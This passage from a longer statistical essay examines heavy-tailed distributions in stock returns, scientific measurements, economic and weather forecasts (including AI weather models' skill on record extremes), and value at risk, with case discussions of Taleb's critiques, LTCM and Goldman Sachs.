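Taleb's partial answer is that kurtosis tends to drop under aggregation in small samples and then jump after a large observation. Fifty-six years contain only about 214 separate periods of 66 days, and 17 years contain about 65, so the figures may be low because the samples lack extreme returns. Kurtosis also falls much more slowly than it would if returns were independent. In that case, excess kurtosis, the amount above 3, would be divided by the number of days, so a series with the median daily figure would have a kurtosis of about 3.07 after 66 days. *Empirical Distributions of Log-Returns* likewise reports that excess kurtosis remains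 large in monthly returns.

Boor, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Power-Law Advantage in the Tails Outweigh the Global q-Gaussian Description?*, find that returns gradually approach a normal distribution as the interval lengthens, at different speeds in different markets. They fitted a q-Gaussian, which is a Student t distribution written with different parameters, to returns over intervals from one minute to several days. Converted into degrees of freedom, their estimates for one-minute returns are between about 2.6 and 3. For five-day returns, they rise to about 4 for 21 US stocks and about 10 for 15 Brazilian ones.

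When they fitted a power law to the largest returns alone, its exponent stayed roughly constant as the interval lengthened. They call this spurious, because a Gaussian would have an infinite exponent. But independent power-law returns would also produce a roughly constant exponent. A very large sum of such returns almost always comes from one large term, so the chance that 66 daily returns add up to more than some very large x is about 66 times the chance that one of them exceeds x. The exponent therefore stays the same, but the power law begins further out in the tail. For Student t returns with three degrees of freedom, the power law overtakes the Gaussian part of the distribution at a little over three standard deviations of the 66-day return. A 56-year record would contain about one observation that extreme.

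Quarterly returns are much closer to Gaussian than daily ones in the range where most of them fall, but we can infer little from that about a once-in-a-century quarter. The extreme tail of long-interval returns may be lighter than a power law, as *Broken Symmetry, Conservation Law, and Scaling in Accumulated Stock Returns* (2026) finds for the S&P 500.

### Volatility that changes over time

The main rival explanation is that each day's noise is light-tailed but its standard deviation changes. Calm and turbulent periods tend to last, a pattern known as volatility clustering. Returns pooled across these periods come from Gaussians of many widths, so they follow the kind of scale mixture that a forecaster gets from being unsure about σ.

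Tim Bollerslev's GARCH model (1986) describes how the width changes. In its simplest form, a return r equals σz, where z is a random shock with a standard deviation of 1, and the next day's variance is

σ²(next) = ω + a·r² + b·σ² = ω + (a·z² + b)·σ².

For the S&P 500, Li and Peng estimate a at 0.101 and b at 0.883. The multiplier M = a·z² + b averages 0.984, so high volatility tends to subside. But with Gaussian shocks, M is above 1 on about 28 percent of days, and a run of such days can make the variance many times larger.

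This repeated multiplication produces a power law even though the shocks themselves don't have heavy tails. When σ² is very large, ω hardly matters. Suppose the chance that σ² exceeds a large x falls as x to the power −s. For tomorrow's variance to exceed x, today's must exceed x/M, which is M to the power s times as likely as today's exceeding x. The distribution can stay the same from day to day only if the average of M to the power s is 1. With Gaussian shocks and Li and Peng's estimates, s is about 2.5. Returns scale with σ rather than σ², so their tail exponent is twice s, or about 4.9.

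A GARCH model with Gaussian shocks therefore explains much of the tail heaviness in the pooled S&P 500 returns, though probably not all of it. The model implies an alpha of 4.9 and a kurtosis of 8.4, while the measured values are 3.3 and 13.8. The kurtosis gap is weak evidence that the model falls short, because raising a to 0.11 and lowering b by the same amount would increase the implied kurtosis to 12.6. But *Statistical Significance of Periodicity and Log-Periodicity with Heavy-Tailed Correlated Noise* also states that GARCH models with Gaussian shocks generally produce too little kurtosis.

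A more direct test is to divide each return by the model's σ for that day and see whether the remaining shocks look Gaussian. Li and Peng found that this reduced the excess kurtosis of S&P 500 returns from about 11 to about 2 and raised alpha from 3.3 to about 4.7. Changing volatility accounted for most of the excess kurtosis, but the shocks still had heavier tails than a Gaussian.

In the same study, the average alpha of the unfiltered losses was about 3.3 during the financial crises of 2000–02, 2008–09 and 2020, and about 3.2 in calmer periods. This similarity suggests that crises mainly widen the distribution, although the crisis periods were short and the comparison could easily have missed a modest change in shape.

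Filtering removes less of the tail heaviness in some other markets. *Stylized facts of the Indian Stock Market* (2019) reports that filtering seemed to have no effect on the estimated tail exponent. *Crashing Together, Rallying Apart* (2026) applied a GARCH model to cryptocurrencies and still found exponents between 2.5 and 3.6 in the filtered returns. Dogecoin's excess kurtosis exceeded 100.

Taleb dismisses GARCH as a "total failure in practice" because it relies on squared returns, which are unstable when tails are heavy. That is a good reason to distrust its parameters. But across the 43 series in his own data, the average size of moves in one period helped predict their average size in the next, which is the pattern GARCH was built to capture. Large deviations did not predict further large deviations.

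A forecaster who updates σ every day needs the tail of the filtered shocks, which for the S&P 500 is lighter than the tail of the pooled returns. Someone estimating the chance of a crash on an unspecified day ten years from now needs the heavier pooled tail, because nobody knows how volatile the market will be then.

### Can data settle the shape of the tail?

*Testing for tail behavior using extreme spacings* (Rojo, 2010) reports Heyde and Kou's conclusion that telling an exponential tail from a power law may take tens or even hundreds of thousands of observations. A hundred thousand daily returns would cover about 400 years of trading.

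Tails are hard to compare in small samples because a distribution with a lighter tail can produce larger deviations at moderate probabilities. Compare a Laplace distribution with a Student t with five degrees of freedom, both with a standard deviation of 1. The deviation exceeded once in 100 observations is 3.26 under the Laplace and 3.12 under the Student t. For the deviation exceeded once in 1,000 observations, the Student t has the larger value, 5.32 against 4.88. A sample of a few hundred therefore contains mostly observations from the range where the Laplace looks heavier, although its tail is lighter.

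*Methods to distinguish between polynomial and exponential tails* (2011) measured how often eight statistical tests rejected an exponential distribution when the data came from a Student t. The rejection rates ranged from 23 to 48 percent with four degrees of freedom and 500 observations, and from 73 to 95 percent with three degrees of freedom and 1,000 observations. These tests assume independent data, so they would do worse on returns with clustered volatility.

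Another test measures how far, on average, observations overshoot a threshold. Under an exponential tail, the average overshoot is the same at every threshold, while under a power law it grows in proportion to the threshold. In Taleb's 43 series of returns, upward moves beyond 5 mean absolute deviations overshot that threshold by an average of 1.5, and those beyond 10 overshot by 3.9. This growth is evidence against one fixed exponential tail, but a light-tailed distribution whose width changes could also produce it.

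The stretched exponential is a more serious alternative to the power law. It gives the chance that a return exceeds x as exp(−(x/d)^c), where d sets the scale, and its tail is heavy if c is below 1. Malevergne, Pisarenko and Sornette compared the two in *Empirical Distributions of Log-Returns*, using 28,415 daily returns of the Dow from 1896 to 2000 and a year of five-minute returns of the Nasdaq. The stretched exponential fitted a wider range of returns, but both described the extremes well and could not be told apart above high enough thresholds.

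However, both fits changed as the authors raised the threshold. The power-law exponent kept rising in three of the four tails they studied, which suggests a tail lighter than a power law. The stretched exponential's c kept falling towards zero, which suggests a tail heavier than any stretched exponential. They concluded that the true tail probably lies between the two families, and that they could not determine its exact form.

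More data may never settle whether market returns have power-law or stretched exponential tails. A stretched exponential with suitable parameters can provably match a power law as closely as desired over any finite range, and every data set covers a finite range. But the choice between them often matters less than the debate suggests. For example, a stretched exponential can be chosen to give the same probabilities at 5 and 10 standard deviations as a Student t with three degrees of freedom, which has power-law tails. Its probability is then half the Student t's at 20 standard deviations and about a tenth at 40. A Laplace distribution, by contrast, understates the Student t's probability at 20 standard deviations by a factor of about 100 million.

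In 2009, Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman proposed what is now a standard procedure for testing power laws. As Boor and colleagues describe it, the analyst tries each observed value as the start of the tail, fits an exponent to the data above it by maximum likelihood, and keeps the starting point that gives the closest fit. The analyst must then compare the power law with other distributions, because fitting will produce an exponent even if the data are Gaussian.

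That comparison is often inconclusive. *Sovereign Stress Avalanches and Network Amplification in Latin America* (2026) applied the procedure to episodes of stress in government bond markets. The lognormal fitted slightly but not significantly better than the power law, and the tail contained only 40 episodes, fewer than the 50 that Clauset and colleagues recommend. Boor and colleagues found that a power law fitted the tails of stock returns better than the q-Gaussian over one to five minutes, but the two were statistically tied at intervals of about 15 to 25 minutes. The tie is little help in judging whether the tail is a power law, because the q-Gaussian also has a power-law tail.

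### What one large deviation can prove

Taleb argues that a single large deviation can rule out a light-tailed distribution, but a calm record can never rule out heavy tails. He calls the first half of this argument "Wittgenstein's ruler", because if you measure a table with a ruler you don't trust, you are also using the table to measure the ruler. This is why he treated the ten-sigma loss at Long-Term Capital Management as evidence against the fund's model.

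A Bayes factor can express the asymmetry. It is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. The table below compares a Gaussian with two heavy-tailed alternatives. The first is a Student t with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation. The second is identical to the Gaussian except for a power-law jump of more than ten standard deviations on one day in 10,000.

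| Evidence | Gaussian compared with Student t | Gaussian compared with rare jumps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 days, none beyond ten standard deviations | 1.5 to 1 in favour | 1.1 to 1 in favour |
| 10,000 days, none beyond ten standard deviations | 66 to 1 in favour | 2.7 to 1 in favour |
| One day beyond ten standard deviations | 3 × 10¹⁹ to 1 against | 7 × 10¹⁸ to 1 against |

One extreme day is stronger evidence for heavy tails than any realistic run of calm days is against them. Calm days are still evidence against a specific heavy-tailed distribution, and after 44 years without a ten-sigma day, the odds against this Student t would be 100 to 1. Using the exact size of every return gives much stronger evidence, because the Student t also has a taller, narrower centre than the Gaussian. If the data are Gaussian, about 46 ordinary observations are typically enough to reach the same odds.

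Taleb's claim that calm periods are no evidence against extreme moves therefore holds only when ordinary data show no sign of the heavy tails, as with the rare jumps in the last column. A currency behaves this way if its government fixes the exchange rate for years and then abandons the policy. Stock returns mostly don't, because they already look non-Gaussian on ordinary days.

The other half of the argument assumes that the standard deviation is correct and constant. Suppose instead that the noise is always Gaussian but σ triples on one day in 100. The chance of a move beyond ten of the usual standard deviations is then about 9 in a million. Such a move is only about 49 times as likely under the Student t as under this model, which is still light-tailed. A ten-sigma day therefore refutes a Gaussian with a fixed, known σ, but it does not show that the noise follows a power law.

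Taleb (2012) proposes that if a variable "could be" power-law distributed, we should treat it as a power law with the lowest possible exponent. This is mathematically correct in the limit of extreme values. If the exponent has a 90 percent chance of being 4 and a 10 percent chance of being 2, the forecast averages the two tails, and nearly all of the probability of sufficiently extreme values comes from the lower exponent.

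The point beyond which the lower exponent dominates depends on the possible exponents and their probabilities. In that example, it is only three times the value where the power law begins. If the exponent is either 3 or 2.5, with the probabilities unchanged, it is 81 times that value. For stock returns whose power law begins at two standard deviations, that would be a daily move of 162 standard deviations, compared with about 25 for the S&P 500 in the crash of 1987.

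## Understated errors in science and forecasting

Scientists and forecasters often publish error bars that can be checked against later results, so their fields offer a way to test whether heavy tails are peculiar to finance, where prices depend on what traders believe. A result far outside its error bar has three possible causes. The noise may be heavy-tailed, the method may contain an unrecognized systematic error, or the process may have changed since the forecaster estimated the error bar. A Student t distribution is the natural remedy only for heavy-tailed noise. Systematic errors need better checks, and a changing process needs a model that adapts.

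### Measuring the same thing twice

A physical constant doesn't change, so a new measurement shows whether the old error bar was wide enough. In 1961 the recommended value for the mass of the electron was 0.510976 MeV/c², with a standard error of 0.000007. The 1990 value was 3.3 of those standard errors higher (Shlyakhter 1994, *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*). In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old values of constants and particle properties with later, much more precise ones, and counted how many had moved by more than 2.3 of the old standard errors. If the errors were Gaussian, about 2 percent of the values would have moved that far, but new values often fell outside the old error bars.

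In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2017) extended the test to about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in physics, medicine and other fields. Bailey compared each measurement with every other measurement of the same quantity, dividing their difference by the pair's combined standard error.

| Measurements | Pairs differing by more than 2 standard errors | By more than 5 | Degrees of freedom of the fitted Student t |
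|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 1.6 |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 7.8% | 1.8 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 2.0 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 2.8 |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 3.3 |
| Gaussian errors with correct error bars | 4.6% | 0.00006% | infinite |

Measurements from different laboratories disagree by more than five sigma about 200,000 times as often as they would under a Gaussian distribution. Counting pairs exaggerates the number of bad measurements, because a single bad one disagrees with all the others. If 6 percent of measurements are badly wrong, about 12 percent of pairs will disagree, but this doubling explains little of the 200,000-fold excess.

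Bailey found that researchers judge the typical size of their errors fairly well, so most of the understatement is in the tail, and wider error bars alone would not fix it. In medicine, multiplying every error bar by 2.15 would raise the Gaussian rate of five-sigma disagreements to the observed 2 percent. But it would also imply that 64 percent of pairs differ by more than one of the original standard errors, when only 47 percent do. It would still understate the rate of ten-sigma disagreements about 900-fold.

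Publication bias is also unlikely to explain the heavy tails. Bailey points out that if errors were Gaussian, journals would have to reject millions of studies for every false five-sigma result they published. The heaviest tails come from comparisons between laboratories, where no participant knows the expected answer or the others' results.

Measurements of a physical constant can't disagree because the constant itself changed, but medical trials may disagree because a treatment really works differently in different populations. The largest inconsistency in Bailey's medical data concerns fever after two types of whooping cough vaccine, and it probably reflects differences in the patients and in how each trial defined and reported minor side effects.

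Heavy-tailed noise is hard to separate from systematic error, but the evidence points mostly to the latter. Repeated measurements with a single instrument share most of their systematic errors, and earlier studies of such measurements found lighter tails, with about three to nine degrees of freedom. Researchers have also traced several large discrepancies to particular mistakes. In 1996, Germany's national metrology institute published a value for Newton's gravitational constant that was 50 standard errors from the accepted one, and researchers took eight years to trace the discrepancy to a faulty assumption about one piece of equipment. At the particle collider LEP, electric current leaking from a nearby railway disturbed the magnets for years before anyone noticed.

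Bailey attributes the power-law shape to the way researchers look for mistakes. An unknown effect that typically shifts results by ten times what a consistency check tolerates will still pass one check by luck about 8 percent of the time, and three independent checks about once in 2,000. The chance of escaping detection therefore falls as a power of the error's size, and more independent checks make the fall steeper. If potential errors also follow a power law, as Bailey assumes, the errors that survive have a power-law tail. The low degrees of freedom in the table would then mean that most measurements had only a few effective checks. This account is plausible, but the fit of a Student t distribution does not prove it.

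More precise instruments don't necessarily make error bars more reliable. *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994) shows that successive measurements of the neutron's lifetime moved closer to the modern value, but their errors did not shrink relative to the stated error bars. As precision improves, smaller systematic errors start to matter, and researchers may not know about those either.

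### Population and energy projections

Shlyakhter applied the same test to projections, which usually come with a low, a medium and a high figure. Publishers rarely attach a probability to the range from low to high, so Shlyakhter assumed it was meant to contain the true value 68 percent of the time and treated half its width as one standard deviation. Assuming a higher probability would make the forecasters look even more overconfident.

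Shlyakhter compared United Nations population projections from the early 1970s with the actual 1985 populations of 164 countries. After excluding countries where the projection missed by ten standard deviations or more, he fitted a curve with an exponential tail to the rest. Under that curve, the probability of a miss of more than four standard deviations is about 23 percent, compared with about 1 in 16,000 under a Gaussian.

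The exclusions undermine the case for an exponential tail. The fitted curve implies that about 2.5 percent of countries should miss by more than ten standard deviations, but Shlyakhter's chapter excluded 31 of the 164 countries, or 19 percent, and Shlyakhter's article excluded 50. The problem is worse for the US government's energy projections for 1990, where about a quarter of the sectors missed by more than 100 standard deviations. The curve fitted to the other sectors puts the probability of such a miss at about 3 in a million billion. Bailey notes that the earlier studies reporting exponential tails in physics had all excluded some measurements too.

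A miss of 100 standard deviations probably results more from an overly narrow forecast range than from the noise. The energy forecasters produced their high and low figures by running one model with different assumptions, such as faster or slower economic growth. If a sector's forecast hardly changed with those assumptions, its range was almost zero, and an ordinary error would equal many standard deviations. In some sectors the high and low figures were identical, so Shlyakhter could not calculate a standard deviation. This is an unrecognized systematic error in how the forecasters expressed uncertainty, and a Student t distribution with the same tiny width would not have corrected it.

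The population misses have more varied causes. Shlyakhter mentions unexpected migration, which changes the process, and politically motivated reporting, which is a systematic error in the data, but the study does not measure how much each contributed. The energy projections cannot establish a cause either. Forecasts made in 1983, 1985 and 1987 had similar errors relative to their ranges, but all three were for 1990, so they shared anything unusual about that year.

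Longer records make it easier to see a process change. Makridakis and Taleb (2009), in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, calculated the standard deviation of daily changes in the Dow Jones Industrial Average for each decade since 1900. It ranged from 0.65 percent in the 1960s to 1.85 percent in the 1930s. A fairly ordinary two-sigma change in the 1930s would have been a 5.7-sigma change in the 1960s. They conclude that a forecaster cannot assume that the average change or the standard deviation will be the same as in the previous decade.

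### Shocks to the economy

Macroeconomists often forecast with a vector autoregression, which predicts each variable from recent values of all the variables. They usually assume the shocks, the part the model cannot predict, are Gaussian. *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers* (2026) applies such a model to 243 quarters of US economic growth, inflation and interest rates, and also considers a version with Student t shocks.

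Economists can compare two such versions using the log predictive density score. Before each quarter, each model produces a probability density for the outcome. The score is the logarithm of that density at the value that occurs, summed or averaged over many quarters, and higher is better. It takes into account how far outside a 95 percent range an outcome falls, which a count of the outcomes inside the range does not.

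A single quarter can therefore decide the comparison, just as a single day can with market returns. If the Student t shocks have three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation as the Gaussian ones, a ten-sigma shock gains the Student t model about 41 points, enough to offset what it would lose over roughly 410 quarters, or more than a century, of Gaussian data. The 243 quarters cover only 61 years. Which model wins may show only whether the sample contained an extreme quarter, such as the start of the pandemic.

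A forecaster also cannot tell from the score alone whether a large shock came from heavy-tailed noise or from a change in volatility. *A Design Concept of Forecasting Software for Normalized Vector Autoregressions* (2026) describes models that allow for both. One component scales each quarter's shock independently, which produces Student t noise. The other is a volatility that changes and persists, as in markets. After a large shock, the persistent component widens the next quarter's forecast, but the independent component does not. The quarters after the shock therefore help distinguish the two explanations, though extreme quarters are so rare that the evidence accumulates slowly.

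According to *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (2025), Todd Clark showed in 2011 that allowing for changing volatility is crucial when forecasting full distributions with vector autoregressions, and a large literature has since confirmed this. Economic shocks may also be asymmetric, to a degree that changes over time. An ordinary Student t distribution is symmetric however heavy its tails, so it would miss this.

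### Errors that stay small

Several of Makridakis and Taleb's own examples don't fit their claim that most real-life series behave like the Dow. In one, they used 13,648 days of Amsterdam weather to test the rule that tomorrow will be like today, wet or dry. The rule was right 69 percent of the time, and the spread of its errors matched the theory closely. A forecast of rain or no rain can only be right or wrong, so it has no extreme errors to underestimate.

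Light-tailed noise is also a good assumption for human height. Makridakis and Taleb predicted the heights of 1,078 sons from their fathers' heights, with a standard error of 6.19 cm. The largest errors in either direction were about 3.7 standard deviations, close to the maximum of about 3.4 that is typical for a Gaussian sample of this size. A Gaussian 95 percent range is therefore reasonable here.

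In every regression with imperfect predictions, the errors are correlated with the outcomes, so the strong correlation between the errors and the sons' heights doesn't support their claim that the uncertainty "cannot be estimated correctly". For example, the formula usually underestimates the heights of unusually tall sons. Since the correlation between fathers' and sons' heights is about 0.5, the errors must have a correlation of about 0.87 with the sons' heights, even if the formula is the best possible. It is more useful to check whether the errors depend on the *fathers'* heights, which are all the forecaster knows in advance.

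Daily temperatures lie between these cases and the Dow. For Paris from 1900 to 2007, Makridakis and Taleb found 175 daily changes beyond three standard deviations. They say a Gaussian would produce 69, but the correct figure for a record of this length is about 106. They also call the 14 falls of more than four standard deviations "a practical impossibility" under a Gaussian, though a Gaussian would produce about one such fall. The tails are moderately heavier than Gaussian. The spread stayed nearly constant from decade to decade, so a long-term change in volatility cannot explain the heavy tails, although differences between seasons might.

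### Record-breaking weather

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026, first released in 2025), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested whether such models can forecast weather more extreme than anything in those decades. They compared three of them, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They counted a value as a record if it went beyond anything seen at the same place in the same calendar month between 1979 and 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records across the grid of land locations.

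Most of the AI models forecast temperature better than HRES over all days, but HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking weather at almost every forecast range. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record.

Zhang and colleagues mainly blame the lack of comparable extremes in the training data, but they also mention the training loss, the quantity that a model learns to minimize. For these models it is squared error, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 30 percent chance of 40°C and a 70 percent chance of 34°C, the best forecast by this measure is 35.8°C. If the old record is 38°C, the model will not forecast a new one, even if it has learned the probabilities perfectly. A forecast of the average also tends to be furthest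 below the outcomes that turn out highest, as with the tall sons, so errors that grow with the size of the record do not prove that the model has an extrapolation problem.

Judging forecasts only on days when a record occurred also favours a model that predicts too many records. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted the false alarms for 2022. HRES missed 47 percent of heat records and GraphCast missed 70 percent. But 65 percent of the heat records that HRES predicted did not happen, compared with 50 percent for GraphCast. When they used a score that penalizes false alarms more than misses, the AI models did better than HRES at longer forecast ranges. In their original study, Zhang and colleagues had checked for false alarms with different measures and still found HRES better.

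The two explanations can be tested more fairly with AI models that forecast a full range of outcomes instead of an average. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two such models with the European Centre's physics ensemble, a set of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. Between 39 and 45 percent of heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble. For the AI models the figure was 9 to 21 percent, depending on the model and the forecast range. This result contradicts the expectation of Zhang and colleagues that these models would also struggle with records because they learn from the same history.

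This suggests the training loss explains much of the earlier shortfall for heat. Wessel and colleagues do not rule out an extrapolation problem, and they studied only temperature in a single year. Their ranking also depends partly on which reconstruction of the weather they use as the truth.

The physics ensemble's misses came mostly from systematic error. Its forecasts were too close together and tended to be too cool. Wessel and colleagues used forecasts from 2018 and 2019 to correct the average and the spread, and replaced the ensemble with a Gaussian distribution, which has no heavy tails. The share of heat records above every forecast then fell to between 9 and 16 percent, about as low as for the AI models.

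The Gaussian predicted about 1.4 times as many heat records as occurred, and Wessel and colleagues suggest that its tail was too heavy for record temperatures. Part of the excess may come from a wrong centre or width, because the Gaussian also predicted about 12 percent too many days in the hottest tenth of the historical range. Even so, replacing it with a heavier-tailed Student t distribution of the same width would probably have made the forecasts of extreme heat worse.

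The climate is also changing, and counts of temperature records show this without any assumption about tails. In a stable climate, a given year is as likely to be the hottest so far as the coldest, whatever the shape of the distribution, so heavy-tailed noise alone would not favour hot records over cold ones. But in 2020 there were nearly five times as many hot records as cold ones. The comparison is rough, since it covers one year and neighbouring places often break records together.

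## Value at risk and Taleb's dispute with risk managers

Banks use similar forecasts to decide how large a trading loss they must be able to absorb. The usual measure is value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed with only a small, stated probability over a stated period. A bank with a one-day 99 percent VaR of $10 million should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in 100, but VaR does not measure how much more. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average of the losses that exceed VaR, so a one-day 97.5 percent ES is the average loss on the worst 2.5 percent of days.

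Derivatives dealers pioneered VaR in the 1980s and early 1990s, according to GlobalCapital's *Limitations Of Value At Risk & Introducing Conditional VaR*. If returns are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, VaR is zσ, where z is the level that a standard Gaussian exceeds with the stated probability q. ES is σφ(z)/q, where φ is the standard Gaussian density. The table compares these figures with those for Student t returns with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation.

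| Measure, in standard deviations | Gaussian | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 95% VaR | 1.64 | 1.36 |
| 99% VaR | 2.33 | 2.62 |
| 99.9% VaR | 3.09 | 5.90 |
| 97.5% ES | 2.34 | 2.91 |
| 99% ES | 2.67 | 4.04 |
| 99.9% ES | 3.37 | 8.90 |

If the returns really follow a Student t distribution, a Gaussian model overstates the 95 percent VaR by 21 percent but understates the 99 percent VaR by 11 percent and the 99.9 percent VaR by 48 percent. *Evaluating the RiskMetrics Methodology in Measuring Volatility and Value-at-Risk in Financial Markets* finds the same pattern in about 1,000 daily prices for each of 30 large US stocks from 1996 to 2000. RiskMetrics, a widely used system from the bank J.P. Morgan, performed well despite assuming Gaussian returns. The paper attributes this to the choice of a 95 percent VaR, where heavy tails have little effect, and finds that the method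 understates risk at higher levels.

VaR can miss a large risk even if the bank knows the distribution exactly. Suppose a bond has a 0.7 percent chance of losing $100 and otherwise loses nothing. Its 99 percent VaR is zero. Two such bonds with independent risks have a 1.4 percent chance of at least one loss, so their combined 99 percent VaR is $100. Measured this way, diversification appears to increase risk. The 97.5 percent expected shortfall is $28 for one bond and $56 for the pair.

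### Where a light tail enters the calculation

The parametric method, one of the three main ways banks calculate VaR, starts with the standard deviation of each position and the correlations between them. For two positions with standard deviations of σ₁ and σ₂ dollars and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the portfolio is σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂. The bank multiplies the square root of this variance by 2.33 to get a 99 percent VaR. That multiplier assumes a normal distribution, which has light tails. The bank could use 2.62 instead to allow for heavier tails.

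Assuming that returns are Gaussian can also exaggerate risk. *WARNING* (2010), an essay on "physics envy" in finance, describes a strategy that gains 2 percent on 55 percent of days and loses 2 percent on the others. The strategy's expected annual return is 65 percent, with a standard deviation of 53 percent, and the essay concludes that a 50 percent loss in the first year would not be rare. Under a Gaussian distribution with that mean and standard deviation, the chance of a loss at least that large is about 1 in 67. But compounding skews annual returns upwards, and if the days are independent, the actual chance is about 1 in 9,000.

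Historical simulation estimates VaR from past price changes, without a formula for the tail. The bank applies the price changes from each of, say, the last 500 days to today's portfolio and ranks the 500 results. The 99 percent VaR is roughly the fifth-largest loss. The method effectively assumes that no loss can exceed the worst of the 500, which is an even lighter tail than a Gaussian. If the days are independent and have the same distribution, tomorrow's loss has a 1 in 501 chance of exceeding all of them, and the method gives no information about how large that loss would be. A calm period also produces a low VaR, however heavy the tails really are.

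In Monte Carlo simulation, an analyst chooses a joint distribution for prices, draws thousands of scenarios from it and recalculates the portfolio's value in each. The recalculation makes the method work well for options, whose values don't move in proportion to prices. But the results still depend on the chosen distribution. In a million draws from a Gaussian, the largest loss is typically just under five standard deviations, and if the real distribution has heavier tails, drawing more scenarios won't correct the error.

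Banks usually apply all three methods to a fixed portfolio valued at current market prices. The estimated value at risk can therefore be too low if the bank has to sell a large position quickly, even when the assumed distribution is correct.

### Taleb and Jorion

The best-known dispute about VaR began with Derivatives Strategy's interview *The World According to Nassim Taleb* (1996), in which Taleb objected to treating financial risk management as engineering. He argued that engineers can rely on models because their models capture physical relationships very well, whereas models in the social sciences rest on strong assumptions. Philippe Jorion, a finance professor and leading advocate of VaR, disagreed. In *Risk2*, Jorion (1996) had acknowledged that sampling error affects VaR figures but still called VaR "an indispensable tool".

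Taleb (1997), in *Against Value-at-Risk*, replied that he and Jorion agreed on many core points but drew different conclusions. Jorion wanted to supplement value at risk with other methods, while Taleb wanted to suspend its use. Taleb saw a contradiction in measuring risk with a tool whose standard error was larger than the risk itself.

That objection is overstated for a 99 percent VaR if the distribution of returns does not change over time. With 250 days of data, the standard error of a VaR read directly from the observed returns is roughly 10 percent of its value for Gaussian returns and 23 percent for Student t returns with three degrees of freedom. Taleb's objection is much more convincing for a 99.9 percent VaR, because 250 days of data will usually contain no loss that large.

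Taleb called it "dangerously naive" to fatten the tails of a model's distribution after each crisis, because people adapt and the next crisis takes a different form. In the crash of 1987, for example, bond prices rose sharply. Traders, including Taleb, who expected the same in the smaller crash of 1989 lost money. He also argued that a bank's own positions carry information that past prices lack. If a bank suddenly finds itself buying more Mexican securities, the seller may know that a devaluation is coming.

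Taleb proposed that risk managers list specific combinations of prices and the loss each would cause, without attaching probabilities. Best, in *VAR VERSUS STRESS TESTING*, similarly argues for setting limits with stress tests, which calculate the loss in chosen scenarios. Best argues that a bank needs to test only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations if it first identifies where its risks are concentrated. Stress tests avoid false precision about rare events, but someone still has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to matter. Taleb later distrusted stress tests because people making that decision tend to underestimate how large outliers can be.

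The two also disagreed about derivatives losses at Procter & Gamble and about Orange County, California, which went bankrupt in 1994 after its investment fund borrowed heavily to bet on interest rates. Defenders of VaR said it would have prevented both. Taleb answered that the cause was extreme leverage (investing with borrowed money), which anyone can measure without probabilities. With leverage of ten to one, a 10 percent fall is enough to bankrupt the investor. This is a good reply, but it undermines his own rule of thumb that "nothing truly harmful can be predictable".

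*Financial Strategy* examines the same two cases along with Barings and Metallgesellschaft, and concludes that most problems with VaR come from how firms use the figure. In his most lasting prediction, Taleb wrote that bankers would use VaR as an "alibi" after a collapse, to show shareholders and taxpayers that they had been diligent and the event had been unforeseeable.

### Long-Term Capital Management

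The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), which had earned nearly 30 percent a year for four years, soon provided a test case. According to *Risk Budgeting*, it told investors that the standard deviation of its returns was $45 million a day and $206 million a month, against capital of $5 billion. The monthly figure is the daily one times the square root of 21, the number of trading days in a month. That calculation is also correct for heavy-tailed returns with a finite variance, but only if losses on one day don't tend to be followed by more losses.

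In August 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt, Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) lost about $1.8 billion, or nearly nine of its monthly standard deviations. If returns were Gaussian, a monthly loss that large would occur about once in 70 million billion years. If they followed a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, it would occur about once in 270 years, or once in 35 years if the true standard deviation was also twice what LTCM reported. A heavier tail alone therefore makes the loss far more likely, but still not something to expect in a four-year record.

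LTCM's loss of $1.8 billion became a crisis because of leverage. The fund had borrowed heavily to hold about $125 billion in assets, and the loss was only about 1.4 percent of them. For an investor who held the same assets without borrowing, that would have been a small monthly loss. Illiquidity made LTCM's losses worse, because other firms held similar positions and LTCM's were too large to sell without moving prices further against it. One day's losses therefore led to more losses the next day, and the square-root calculation ignores this dependence. In September, 14 financial institutions put in $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly collapse.

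Badly designed bonuses explain less of LTCM's failure, because the partners had much of their own wealth in the fund. They had strong reasons to avoid ruin but still took on too much leverage, probably because they trusted their risk estimates.

Some critics also blamed VaR for the turmoil, arguing that many firms with similar limits would have to sell at the same time. Jorion replied in 2002 that there was "no evidence" that VaR-based systems destabilize the financial system (*VAR “not to blame” for 1998 crisis, says leading academic*). In 1998, banks had only just begun to use their own VaR models to set capital, so that year offered little evidence either way.

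### Goldman Sachs in August 2007

In a similar case, Goldman Sachs reported "25-standard deviation moves". Commentators at the time said that such a move should occur once in 100,000 years, but under a Gaussian, a move of about 5.4 standard deviations is already that rare. Dowd and colleagues compare the Gaussian probability of a 25-standard-deviation move with that of winning the UK National Lottery 21 or 22 times in a row. They note that other institutions reported such losses too, and question whether firms this unlucky should manage other people's money.

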